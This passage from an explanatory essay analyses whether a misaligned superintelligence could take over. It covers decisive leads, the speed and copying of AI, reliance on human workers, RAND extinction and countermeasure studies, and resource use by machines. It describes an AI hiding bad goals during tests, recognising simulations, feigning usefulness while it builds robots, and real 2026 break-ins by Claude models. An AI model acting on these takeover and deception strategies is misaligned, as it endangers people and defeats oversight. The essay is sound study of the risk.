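Others expect to learn much more along the way. *Irretrievability* also quotes Paul Christiano, who thinks people will get a lot of feedback about what works from experiments and trial and error, as in ordinary research. Marks objects that talk of a "first critical try" understates how much people can learn from tries that aren't critical. If ability grows in steps, developers will have worked on many systems before one can take over, so "last try" might be a better name for the critical one.

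In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether a critical try has to happen at all. He ties the idea to a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly the ability of AIs to kill or disempower all humans if they try. In one version, a single AI could do this without help from other AIs. If people always kept enough power to prevent this, the critical try would never come. People could also learn from less than catastrophic failures, and might even catch AIs trying and failing to take over.

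The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems, and his critics don't think anyone could recover from losing to a superintelligence. They mainly disagree about how closely the last safe system will resemble the first dangerous one, and how long people will have to study the safe one. If the dangerous system is only slightly more capable than one developers have worked with for years, most of what they learned should still apply. But if capability doubles several times before investigators understand and fix a failure, the fix may no longer work on the systems it is meant for.

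Even if growth were slow, tests on systems too weak to defeat humanity couldn't show what a system would do with a real chance of winning. Researchers can simulate that chance, but a system able to take a real one may also recognise a simulation. This is the strongest reason to think that the critical try would differ from everything before it. The try could still succeed, because a system with good goals would have no reason to take the chance.

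Early failures also help only if people act on them. In Bostrom's story, anyone who urged caution would face a record of false alarms, test results that counted against their case, an industry with a lot of money at stake, and scientists who had built their careers on the work.

So far, weaker systems have failed first, and developers have made some use of the warning. In Anthropic's simulated rerun of one of the 2026 break-ins, newer Claude models were willing to do severe harm much less often than the model involved. This fits what Marks and Christiano expect. But the original break-ins, which Anthropic blamed partly on recklessness, are more like Bostrom's truck crash than his treacherous turn. Better judgement might prevent more failures of that kind, but it would also help a system with bad goals choose when to strike.

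## Could people stop it once it was acting in the world?

A misaligned system that passed its makers' tests would still have to overcome everyone else. People have armies and other AI systems, and they run the factories and power stations that any AI needs. Their ability to stop it would depend on how far ahead of those other AI systems it was and how quickly it could turn good plans into physical results.

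### How a lead could become decisive

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes a first-mover effect in which the first AI past some threshold of ability could wipe out humanity if its goals were bad, or stop any later AI from doing so if its goals were good. The threshold might be the point where an AI can keep improving itself, or where it gains fast machinery for acting on the physical world. As an example, he notes that chimpanzees are very close evolutionary relatives of humans, but humans developed speech and abstract thought a little earlier and ended up with all the technology.

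Bostrom uses the related term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whoever holds such a lead might not use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. Some prominent people, including Bertrand Russell, wanted it to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before that changed, but it did neither.

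An attack might not have worked. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world with its first few bombs. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. A third added that a government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of destruction, while an AI with enough to gain might take it.

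The size of a project's lead in ability depends on whether growth is steady, accelerating or slowing. Suppose two projects follow the same curve six months apart, and ability doubles every four months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, and will still be ahead by that factor in five years. If growth accelerates, the same six months contain more and more doublings, so the factor grows, and if growth slows, the factor shrinks.

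The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than a rival six months behind. The slowing and accelerating columns use the feedback model of AI research with *r* = 0.7 and *r* = 1.4. In each column, the doubling that the leader starts in month 0 takes four months.

| Month | Each doubling 35% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 18% shorter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
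| 6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 22 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 93 |

In the last column, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of about 2 to more than 90 in under two years, although the rival is never more than six months behind. The model breaks down soon afterwards, because it predicts infinite ability in month 22. Nobody knows how large a factor would be decisive. A system 2.8 times as capable as its rivals might win easily or might gain very little from the difference, depending on what "capable" measures.

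In a similar example from Bostrom, a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A rival starts six months later. The leader finishes in month 12, three months before the rival's system starts doing most of the work of improving itself.

Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the twentieth century, including the atomic bomb and the first satellites, and found that the second country was one month to five years behind the first. A six-month lead would be ordinary by that standard, so he thinks two projects are very unlikely to go through a takeoff of days or weeks at the same time. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would probably go through it together.

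### Hanson's case for many rivals

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any one project could get so far ahead. He debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in 2008, and they later released the debate as a book. Hanson repeated his case when Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out.

Hanson thinks "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes thousands of separate skills or modules. Innovators around the world improve these modules a little at a time and usually sell the results, which pays for their next project and lets others build on their work. To overtake the world, one project would have to improve thousands of modules faster than everyone else combined. Better software helps make more software, but it helps the project's rivals too. A project that kept its discoveries secret would lose the income from selling them. Hanson compares the idea of one project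 inventing superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines creating it by himself.

In KatjaGrace's discussion, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it only about $10 trillion of output a year, roughly an eighth of the world's total at the time. With a thousandfold gain, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces. He also thought others were more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets by force than the company was to start seizing theirs.

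Another participant replied that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the whole world if it could control the right part of it, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. The starting budget has also become less of an obstacle, since a company that spends $50 billion a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same $10 trillion.

Hanson's forecasts have a mixed record. In 2014 he thought software might rival human abilities "in centuries", which now looks much too slow. Companies have also built systems that improve at thousands of tasks through one training process, which does not fit his picture of modules that people perfect separately. But he seems to have been right so far about rivals. Several companies build similar systems by similar methods. In November 2026 Epoch AI found that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, from two different companies, were roughly level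 on its index of standard tests, though Claude was well ahead on the tasks from Epoch's own work.

Comparisons of released models may also miss a more important lead, because Anthropic has a stronger model that it hasn't released, and its competitors may too. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which could mean that the gap between the companies is starting to widen. If two companies start level and one doubles its AI's ability every four months while the other takes eight, the first company's AI will be 2.8 times as capable as the other's after a year and eight times as capable after two. But METR's estimate was lower when it included other companies' models, and nobody knows whether competitors are getting a similar boost from their own AI.

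Followers also copy leaders by reading published research, hiring away staff and sometimes stealing. Bostrom thinks this usually makes a lead harder to keep, but that it might not if the leader got far enough ahead. Secrecy can delay copying. China kept silk-making secret for over two thousand years, and British government cryptographers knew two of the main ideas of modern encryption several years before academics published them in the 1970s. An AI could keep secrets better than a company of people because rivals can't hire it away, but they could still catch up at once by stealing a copy of it.

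In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that one project could gain a decisive lead even if AI improved gradually and many projects took part. He later added a note saying the original argument "made a big mistake". The claim may still be true, but the arithmetic above gives it only conditional support. A gradual start is much more compatible with a decisive lead if growth speeds up later.

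Even if Hanson is right, rivals would protect people only if some of them were on people's side. A group of equally strong AI systems with good goals could probably contain one with bad goals, much as police contain criminals. But if all of them were indifferent to people, they might keep each other in check and still leave people with no say. One bad system might also do serious harm before the others reacted. Yudkowsky compares building one AI after another to dealing from a pack of cards, where the ace of clubs eventually turns up. If a single bad system could destroy everyone, and no good system could prevent it, someone would eventually build that bad system.

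### Speed

Nerve cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips switch billions of times. Yudkowsky bases the millionfold speed-up in his scenario on this difference in hardware. At that speed, a week would allow more than 19,000 years of thought. The speed-up isn't a measurement of any AI, and a system that needed many steps of computation for each step of thought would be slower.

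Running a mind faster also doesn't necessarily make it smarter. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of life. But the scenario assumes a mind already at least as good as a brilliant scientist's, and 19,000 years of that mind's thinking is much harder to dismiss.

The physical world would slow it down most. Suppose an engineering project needs fifty experiments, each of which takes two weeks and depends on the result of the one before. The project would take nearly two years, however fast anyone thinks. A better scientist could predict some of the results and run the remaining experiments in batches. If five rounds were enough, the project would take ten weeks. Thinking can therefore replace many experiments, but it can't speed up the ones that remain. An AI that thought a million times faster than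 a person could do the equivalent of 38,000 years of human thinking during each two-week experiment.

*My Takeaways From AI 2027* (Alexander, 2025), a commentary on the AI 2027 scenario, argues that speed matters most for research on AI itself. The AI researchers surveyed for the scenario mostly expected that AI helpers would make their research somewhat faster even without more computing power. In the scenario these gains compound, and AI goes from automating research to superintelligence in about a year. The result is a data centre full of superintelligences that have not yet faced most real-world obstacles, such as regulations and the time it takes to build factories. If this is roughly right, the AI would for a time be far better than people at planning but still have few ways to act.

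### Copies and coordination

A finished AI can be copied in the time it takes to transfer its files, while a human expert takes decades to train. But each copy needs chips to run on. If one copy needs 100 chips, a company with 100,000 chips can run only a thousand copies at once. Running fewer copies at a higher speed wouldn't avoid this limit, because the chips limit the total amount of thinking. Chips come from a small number of factories that take years to build, and large groups of chips need as much electricity as a town. Large-scale copying would therefore be slower than the transfer time suggests, and easier to detect.

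More efficient software would ease the limit. An AI could also break into other people's computers, though scattered ordinary machines would be a poor substitute for a data centre.

Bostrom thinks copies of an AI would work together unusually well. Human organisations lose effort to bureaucracy and conflicting interests, and someone in a large conspiracy usually talks. The copies need not have separate interests, so nobody could bribe one to inform on the rest. This would be a large advantage for a system carrying out a long secret plan.

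Whether the copies would cooperate depends on what they want. If a thousand copies all want there to be more paperclips, they have no reason to compete, but if each one wants to keep itself running, they are rivals for the same chips. Training might produce either kind of goal, and copies with different instructions and experiences could come to want different things. Identical copies also have the same weaknesses. If investigators captured one and found an input that reliably confused it, the same input would probably confuse the others.

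People coordinate badly by comparison, but they have some practice at acting together in emergencies, and the eight billion of them have different habits and blind spots. An AI that could fool most people would still have to avoid alarming the few it couldn't, if those few could persuade others.

### Skill, and the need for human hands

Technical skill would matter most where software already controls something valuable. The 2026 break-ins by Claude models show that AI can get into real companies' systems without anyone intending it. A superintelligence would presumably be much better at this, and at writing persuasive messages, finding money and designing machines. But it would still need someone or something to build the machines.

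The best reason to think a takeover would be slow is probably that every data centre depends on people who maintain power lines, replace broken parts, mine copper and run chip factories. An AI that attacked these people too early would cut off its own electricity.

A misaligned superintelligence might not have to attack anyone. Companies already hire workers they never meet, and most people who make a component don't know what it is for. An AI with money could hire people in the same way to build what it needed. It might also look for allies. In KatjaGrace's discussion, one commenter cites the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, each by a few hundred men with better technology. Others object that the Spanish had help from disease and from large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could have local help as well. Its takeover might look like a war between human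 factions, with the AI as a very good adviser to one of them.

Robots could eventually end an AI's dependence on people. RAND, an American policy research organisation, warns of a future in which millions of robots are "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also thinks that existing safety practices for computer-controlled machines could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. How fast robots could replace workers depends on how fast they could multiply. An AI that controlled a million robots and needed a billion would have to double their number about ten times. That would take ten years if the robots and the factories they ran doubled every year, or two and a half years if they doubled every three months.

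During those years, people could still cut the power, but they would need to know that something was wrong. An AI waiting for more robots would have a strong reason to seem useful.

### Would it need nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario avoids most of these delays because the AI has molecular nanotechnology, machines that assemble things atom by atom, within a week. *Total Nano Domination* explains that machines able to make nearly anything, including more of themselves, would automate much of the manufacturing in their own supply chain, so their owner might have little need to trade with anyone.

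Some chemists think such machines are impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, raised two objections in 2001. A machine that places individual atoms would need several tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms around the reaction, but the fingers would be made of atoms too, so there wouldn't be room for them all. The atoms would also stick to the fingers, so the machine couldn't put them in the right place.

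K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had made the idea famous, replied that his designs had no such fingers. They would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position to react through ordinary chemistry, as enzymes do in living cells. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and can't make materials such as steel or silicon chips. The US National Research Council reviewed the subject in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate this kind of manufacturing might become.

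Smalley's objections seem stronger against a machine that can build anything than against molecular machinery in general. Bacteria are molecular machines that copy themselves, some in less than an hour, so such machines are possible. But bacteria don't show that anyone could design something far more versatile.

The one-week timetable is even more doubtful. It would require thinking to replace nearly all of the usual trial and error, so that unfamiliar machinery worked almost the first time. The first problem Yudkowsky's AI solves is how proteins fold. Since 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has been able to predict most protein shapes accurately. This has been very useful to biologists, but it hasn't brought anyone close to a general-purpose molecular factory. The AI in the story is far more capable than AlphaFold and would work on the later steps too, but AlphaFold's results give some reason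 to think that those steps contain most of the difficulty.

Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the argument doesn't depend on nanotechnology, and the original chapter supports them. It describes the AI's aim as rapid infrastructure, meaning any fast way to affect the physical world on a large scale, and gives nanotechnology as one example. If one path is blocked, the AI looks for another. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists several destructive technologies that rapid progress might bring, including nanotechnology, biological weapons, drone swarms and things nobody has yet thought of.

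That reply works, but it weakens the argument. Without nanotechnology or something equally fast, the AI would need people for longer, and its takeover would probably take years instead of days. People could still lose, but Yudkowsky's claim that they would already have lost by the time they thought of doing something would no longer be true.

### RAND's study of extinction

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), by Michael Vermeer, describes a RAND study he led on whether an AI could kill everyone using means that people already understand. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute this with scenarios based on nuclear war, disease and climate change. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether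 it would want to.

A RAND group found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but people are so numerous and widely scattered that some would most likely survive even if an AI launched every warhead. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the group's conclusion that it could not say whether disease was a likely extinction risk but could not rule it out. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover, so the AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.

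Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. The group concluded that deliberately mass-producing them could make the whole planet uninhabitable, which carbon dioxide alone would not do. It was less clear why anyone would need an AI for this, or how an AI could hide the production from monitors for long enough.

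In every scenario, the AI would need four things: a goal of causing extinction, control over important physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. The Sociable quotes the group as saying that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The study is therefore more reassuring about present systems than future ones, since Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

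An indifferent optimiser could still meet the first requirement, because it could adopt extinction as a means to something else, such as preventing people from building a rival. The group limited itself to three familiar threats, which is sensible for checking the details, but a superintelligence would be dangerous largely because it could find methods that nobody had examined.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the study treats extinction as something the AI must achieve while people are still resisting. Once people had permanently lost control, the AI could take as long as it liked. This criticism is fair if the AI's control would last. It also means that the study's most reassuring numbers have little to do with whether people could stop an AI, since eight hundred thousand survivors in isolated settlements might save the species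 but could not run a government or an army.

### RAND's study of countermeasures

Later the same year, in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) instead assumed that an AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world and posed an imminent catastrophic threat. He asked what the United States could do on its own at short notice. He examined a sample of three options that might have global reach and worked out what would have to be true for each to succeed.

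The most drastic way to stop a misaligned superintelligence would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Ordinary building materials would shield many computers, and nobody can know how much damage the pulses would do without trying it. Vermeer roughly estimates that exposing a tenth of the world's land to strong pulses would take about 150 explosions. The pulses would also wreck the power grids that people need to survive and fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

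A second option is to shut down the internet to stop the AI from spreading or coordinating its copies. But engineers designed the internet to keep working when parts of it fail. There is no single switch, and most of the important organisations, many of them outside the United States, would have to act together. A capable AI might find other connections. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it from every infected machine without the internet to organise the work.

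The third option is to fight it with other AI. One kind of program would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. Another would hunt the rogue system down and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but nobody has built them. It also may not be possible to build a hunter that is capable enough to win and stays under human control. The hunter would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it entire data centres while the rogue AI had to find computers wherever it could.

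Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work reliably, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing a crisis matters most. He calls the analysis preliminary, and he tested none of the options. He is pessimistic partly because he starts with an AI that has already spread around the world, when easier remedies have failed or come too late. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or bargain with the AI, though he thinks these would probably be critical parts of an overall strategy.

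Local measures work only if people know what to switch off. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was responsible, because the international response depended on it. Suppose that took four weeks, and the AI began in one data centre and doubled the number it occupied every week. By the time the officials were sure, it would occupy sixteen data centres, perhaps in several countries.

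## How would its use of matter and energy harm people?

Premise 5 is that using the matter and energy people need to live would serve an indifferent system's goals. Yudkowsky's sentence about atoms, taken literally, gives an AI little reason to kill anyone, because human bodies contain very little of any material.

### How much is in a human body?

*The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that living things hold about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion and people 0.06 billion. Carbon makes up about 15% of an animal's living weight, according to a conversion in *Quantifying the relationship between genetic diversity and population size*, so all human bodies together weigh about 0.4 billion tonnes. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10^21 tonnes, so people make up less than one part in ten trillion of it.

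Burning every human body would release less energy than the Earth absorbs from the Sun in a minute, and burning the whole biosphere would release about as much as the Earth absorbs in two days. The biosphere contains 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to about 1,100 billion tonnes of dry matter. If that burned like wood, at 19 million joules per kilogram, it would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to NASA's *Climate and Earth's Energy Budget*, or 1.2 × 10^17 watts over its whole surface.

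Nate Soares, giving a higher figure from memory, has said that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The numbers in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) give the same ratio. But Freitas counts only land, which has about three times as much life per square metre as the planet as a whole, and only the visible light that arrives in an eight-hour day. Those two choices explain most of the difference.

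Soares's main point holds either way. A system could use both sunlight and forests, as long as burning the forests gave more energy than collecting them used. Freitas adds that living things are an unusually good raw material for machines built of carbon, because they also supply fuel and ordinary rock contains only about a thousandth as much carbon by weight. Still, a system that needed only carbon could find at least 150,000 times as much in coal as in people.

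The larger danger is to people's habitat. Bar-On and colleagues report that the total mass of plants has roughly halved since before human civilisation. Much of that loss came from clearing land for farms, which harmed the animals living there even when the farmers had no use for their bodies.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Brakes turn a car's motion into heat, and a computer does the same with its electricity. The Earth can get rid of this heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more.

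Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put human energy use at about 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight, and far less than the 2.7 watts of heating from the greenhouse gases people have added to the air. To see what growth would do, let *q* be the waste heat in watts per square metre. The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, and radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature. The planet therefore settles at a new temperature that is higher by:

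288 × ((1 + *q*/240)^(1/4) − 1)

| Doublings of energy use | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming (°C) | Time, if each doubling takes 30 years | Time, if each takes 1 year |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 | now | now |
| 6 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 180 years | 6 years |
| 9 | 20 | 6 | 270 years | 9 years |
| 10 | 41 | 12 | 300 years | 10 years |
| 12 | 164 | 40 | 360 years | 12 years |

After nine doublings of energy use, waste heat would equal nearly a tenth of absorbed sunlight, and the planet would be about 6 °C warmer. Balbi and Lingam cite modelling in which rapid warming of that size might collapse biodiversity worldwide. Warming of 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people and most other mammals. At about 42 °C, the planet could start losing its water to space.

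Human energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1800, doubling every 35 years. If that growth continued, people would cause 6 °C of warming on their own in about three centuries, even with no carbon emissions. A fast-growing machine economy would leave less time. If its energy use doubled every year, warming would rise from 6 °C to 40 °C in only three years.

The formula leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice and extra water vapour, which would probably make the warming worse. It also gives the temperature at which the planet would eventually settle. Because the sea takes years to warm, the actual temperature would lag behind the table if growth were very fast. More efficient machines would help little. If they produced a tenth as much heat for the same work, they would delay each line of the table by just over three doublings.

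This part of the argument is ordinary physics, but it depends on having a source for all that energy. After nine doublings, the Earth's entire supply of coal, including undiscovered deposits, would last only a year or two, so an industry of that size would need an enormous amount of nuclear power or sunlight.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, since they warm the planet only by absorbing light it would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that for perfect panels the extra heat is about 30% of the power supplied. But after eight doublings, panels that turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would cover most of the world's land, including the farms, so people would run short of food before they got too hot.

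A misaligned system would have some reason to avoid overheating the planet, because computers are harder to cool in hotter surroundings. But this would not protect people, because well-designed machines could tolerate temperatures that would seriously harm people and crops.

### How fast could industry double?

The doubling time of one year is based on an estimate in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast an economy could grow if AI and robots did all the work and all output went into expansion. The estimate uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

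Today, a country that doubled its number of factories would have nobody to staff the extra ones, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Much of the rest replaces things that have worn out. If factories could make their own workers, this limit would disappear. Binder finds that such an economy would double roughly every year using the production methods of 2017, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Robots and chips are such a small part of the total that making them ten times as expensive would hardly change the result.

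Growth would be slower at the start because the robots don't exist yet. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If total energy use followed that path and then doubled every year, it would double nine times in 13 years. Without fossil fuels, Binder expects doubling times closer to two years, so the nine doublings would take 20 years.

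The estimate depends on an AI that can do physical work as well as people can, and Binder says current systems are not close. Extending the estimate over nine doublings, to an economy about 500 times the size of today's, is also risky. Binder thinks there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's, but also that new technology would make the 2017 methods irrelevant within a few doublings.

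Two of the usual reasons for expecting slower growth don't apply well here. Regulation could delay automation, but premise 5 applies only after people have lost control. Growth would also be slower if people consumed part of the output, and Binder calculates that an economy that reinvested only half would double every 20 months. But an indifferent optimiser would have no reason to set anything aside for people, except perhaps while it still needed their help.

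Growth is much faster in some estimates. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week. They divide the growth into three phases: first AI directs human workers, then machines copy themselves without people, and finally factories build things with atomic precision. The first phase needs little new hardware, but the last depends on technology that nobody has and whose feasibility chemists such as Richard Smalley have disputed.

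### Machines that copy themselves

The extreme version of fast industry is a microscopic machine that eats living things and turns them into copies of itself. This is usually called "grey goo", but Freitas calls it ecophagy, or eating the environment, and in his paper he tries to work out how fast it could happen.

Freitas estimates that a basic machine would need about 70 million atoms and could copy itself in perhaps 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, the descendants of a single machine could consume the biosphere in a little over two hours. Waste heat would slow it a great deal. Freitas assumes that building a kilogram of these machines uses about 100 million joules, all of which ends up as heat near the ground. To keep the warming to about 4 °C, the machines would have to take about 20 months. Bar-On and colleagues later found half as much living carbon as Freitas assumed, which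 would shorten this to about ten months.

The heat limit follows from physics, but the machine exists only as a rough design. It would have to digest wood, leaves, insects and everything else, and Freitas thinks it very unlikely that anyone would build one by accident. A design that used a thousandth of the energy would run far faster, but he knew of none.

Freitas found this reassuring because people would have time to respond to slow machines and could detect fast ones by their heat. He thought defences were feasible, though *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that they would take significant effort to develop and deploy. But the 4 °C limit matters only to an attacker that wants to avoid notice. A system that had already defeated people could let its machines run hotter. By Freitas's figures, if they heated the surface to the boiling point of water, the final doubling would take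 less than two weeks.

He also considers machines that float in the air and run on sunlight and carbon dioxide. About 370 million tonnes of them, close to the combined weight of all human bodies, would be enough to block most of the sunlight reaching the ground. They could go from blocking 1% to full strength in three and a half hours. This is as speculative as the rest, but it shows that the harm a machine could cause depends little on how much matter it uses.

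### Taking Mercury apart

The Earth can shed only so much heat, so an industry that kept growing would have to move into space. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, and less than one part in two billion of that reaches the Earth. A Dyson swarm is a hypothetical mass of collectors around the Sun that would capture most of its light.

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to take Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm, a large group of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to know how easily a civilisation could spread to other galaxies, and so how surprising it is that no aliens have arrived; they were not writing about hostile AI.

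The plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Automated machines use the power to mine the planet and launch material into space, where other machines turn half of it into lightweight mirrors and their supporting equipment. The mirrors focus sunlight onto generators, which beam power back to Mercury for more mining. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the captured sunlight becomes usable power, that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material, and that each batch takes five years to process and put into orbit. They calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days.

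A rough calculation shows how quickly a swarm of mirrors made from Mercury's rock could grow. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about nine million joules, and each square metre of mirror requires nearly eight kilograms of rock. Sunlight there is strong enough for a square metre of mirror to collect the energy to launch the rock for another in about three days. In five years it collects enough for more than 600. Six rounds of this, or 30 years, would turn one square kilometre of mirror into a swarm with about 80 million times the area of the Earth's surface.

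The result is not very sensitive to the assumptions. If lifting the material took a hundred times as much energy, each round would multiply the swarm by about seven or eight, and the job would take about a century. But the plan does need the feedback. If the collectors couldn't power the construction of more collectors, or if the machinery needed a steady supply of parts from Earth, the growth would not start.

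Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build. Their plan uses well-established figures for Mercury's mass, the Sun's output and the energy needed to leave the planet, but it also depends on automated mines, self-copying factories and power beams that are unproven. Nobody has mined another planet even on a small scale, and Armstrong and Sandberg say they are worried about how to cool Mercury's hot core as they dig into it. They thought that AI and self-copying machines would plausibly be available within "the next few millennia". The 31 years therefore start when all this equipment works and don't include the time needed to develop it. A superintelligence might shorten that development time a great deal, but that is a judgement about engineering ability.

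### When would the Earth go dark?

On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, the swarm of mirrors would double about every eight months towards the end. The digging would remove most of Mercury's mass in its last four years, and the final batches would take up to five more years to reach their orbits. The mirrors would circle between the Sun and the Earth, so the Earth's loss of sunlight would grow exponentially with the swarm.

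How much light the swarm blocked would also depend on how the mirrors were arranged. If they were perfectly coordinated, no mirror would shade another, and a swarm with the same area as a full sphere would block all the light. If the orbits were random, some mirrors would overlap. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) gives the share blocked by randomly orbiting mirrors as 1 − e^(−*τ*), where *τ* is the area of the mirrors divided by the area of the sphere.

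| Years before completion | Light blocked, no overlap | Light blocked, random orbits |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 13% | 12% |
| 1 | 35% | 30% |
| 0 | 100% | 63% |

For about thirty years, people on Earth would hardly notice a difference in the sunlight. After that, the loss would be obvious for perhaps four years, but by then the swarm would control far more energy than all of human industry.

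The Earth might not freeze, because a swarm that uses sunlight must also give off waste heat, and much of that heat would still reach the Earth as infrared radiation unless the swarm sent it elsewhere. But plants can't live on infrared, so harvests would fail even if the planet stayed warm. A gap in the swarm could let sunlight reach the Earth, if the system had a reason to leave one.

With that much power available, the Earth itself would become a source of material. Pulling it apart against its own gravity would take about 2 × 10^32 joules, which the Sun gives off in about a week. Yudkowsky's sentence about an AI using people's atoms would then be almost literally true, although the system would be taking the planet apart for its rock and metal, and people would be only a tiny fraction of the material.

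The harm doesn't require any of the later stages. An industry that stayed on the Earth and used only familiar kinds of machinery could make the planet unliveable through heat or the loss of farmland. The Dyson swarm matters mainly as an answer to the hope that a superintelligence would move into space and leave the Earth alone, since it could move into space and still take the Earth's sunlight.

A better hope is that a superintelligence might not want to expand so much. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that dislike change or don't care about growth. It argues that if several AIs held power, just one that wanted fast growth would be enough to cause it, unless the others stopped it. Even slow-growing AIs might kill people as a side effect of something else.

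Redwood Research thinks that if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But it puts the chance of human extinction by that route at only about 15% if AIs take over, mostly because it thinks such AIs would probably have at least a slight motive to spare people.

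## Would it have a reason to leave people alive?

The solar system has room for far more industry than the Earth does, so a superintelligence might seem to have no need of the planet people live on. The Earth also receives very little of the Sun's light. To work out its share, picture a sphere around the Sun with the Earth on its surface. If *d* is the distance to the Sun, the sphere has an area of 4π*d*². The Earth blocks a disc of area π*r*², where *r* is its radius. With *r* at 6,370 kilometres and *d* at 150 million, the Earth's share is:

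*r*² ÷ 4*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

The Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Some people who favour faster AI development conclude from this that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that a sacrifice being small is no reason to make it. The same share of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which he puts at $170 billion, is about $77, and Arnault won't send $77 to everyone who would like it. If he spent $77 on each of a series of random things until he ran out of money, he could pay for only about two billion of them, so any particular one would very probably get nothing.

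Arnault would presumably pay $77 to save eight billion lives, because he cares whether people live. But Yudkowsky's comparison is only about goals that someone has no interest in. He adds that an AI that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing food takes much more, because crops capture so little of the light, but the sunlight that reaches the Earth would still be plenty.

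### What sparing people would cost

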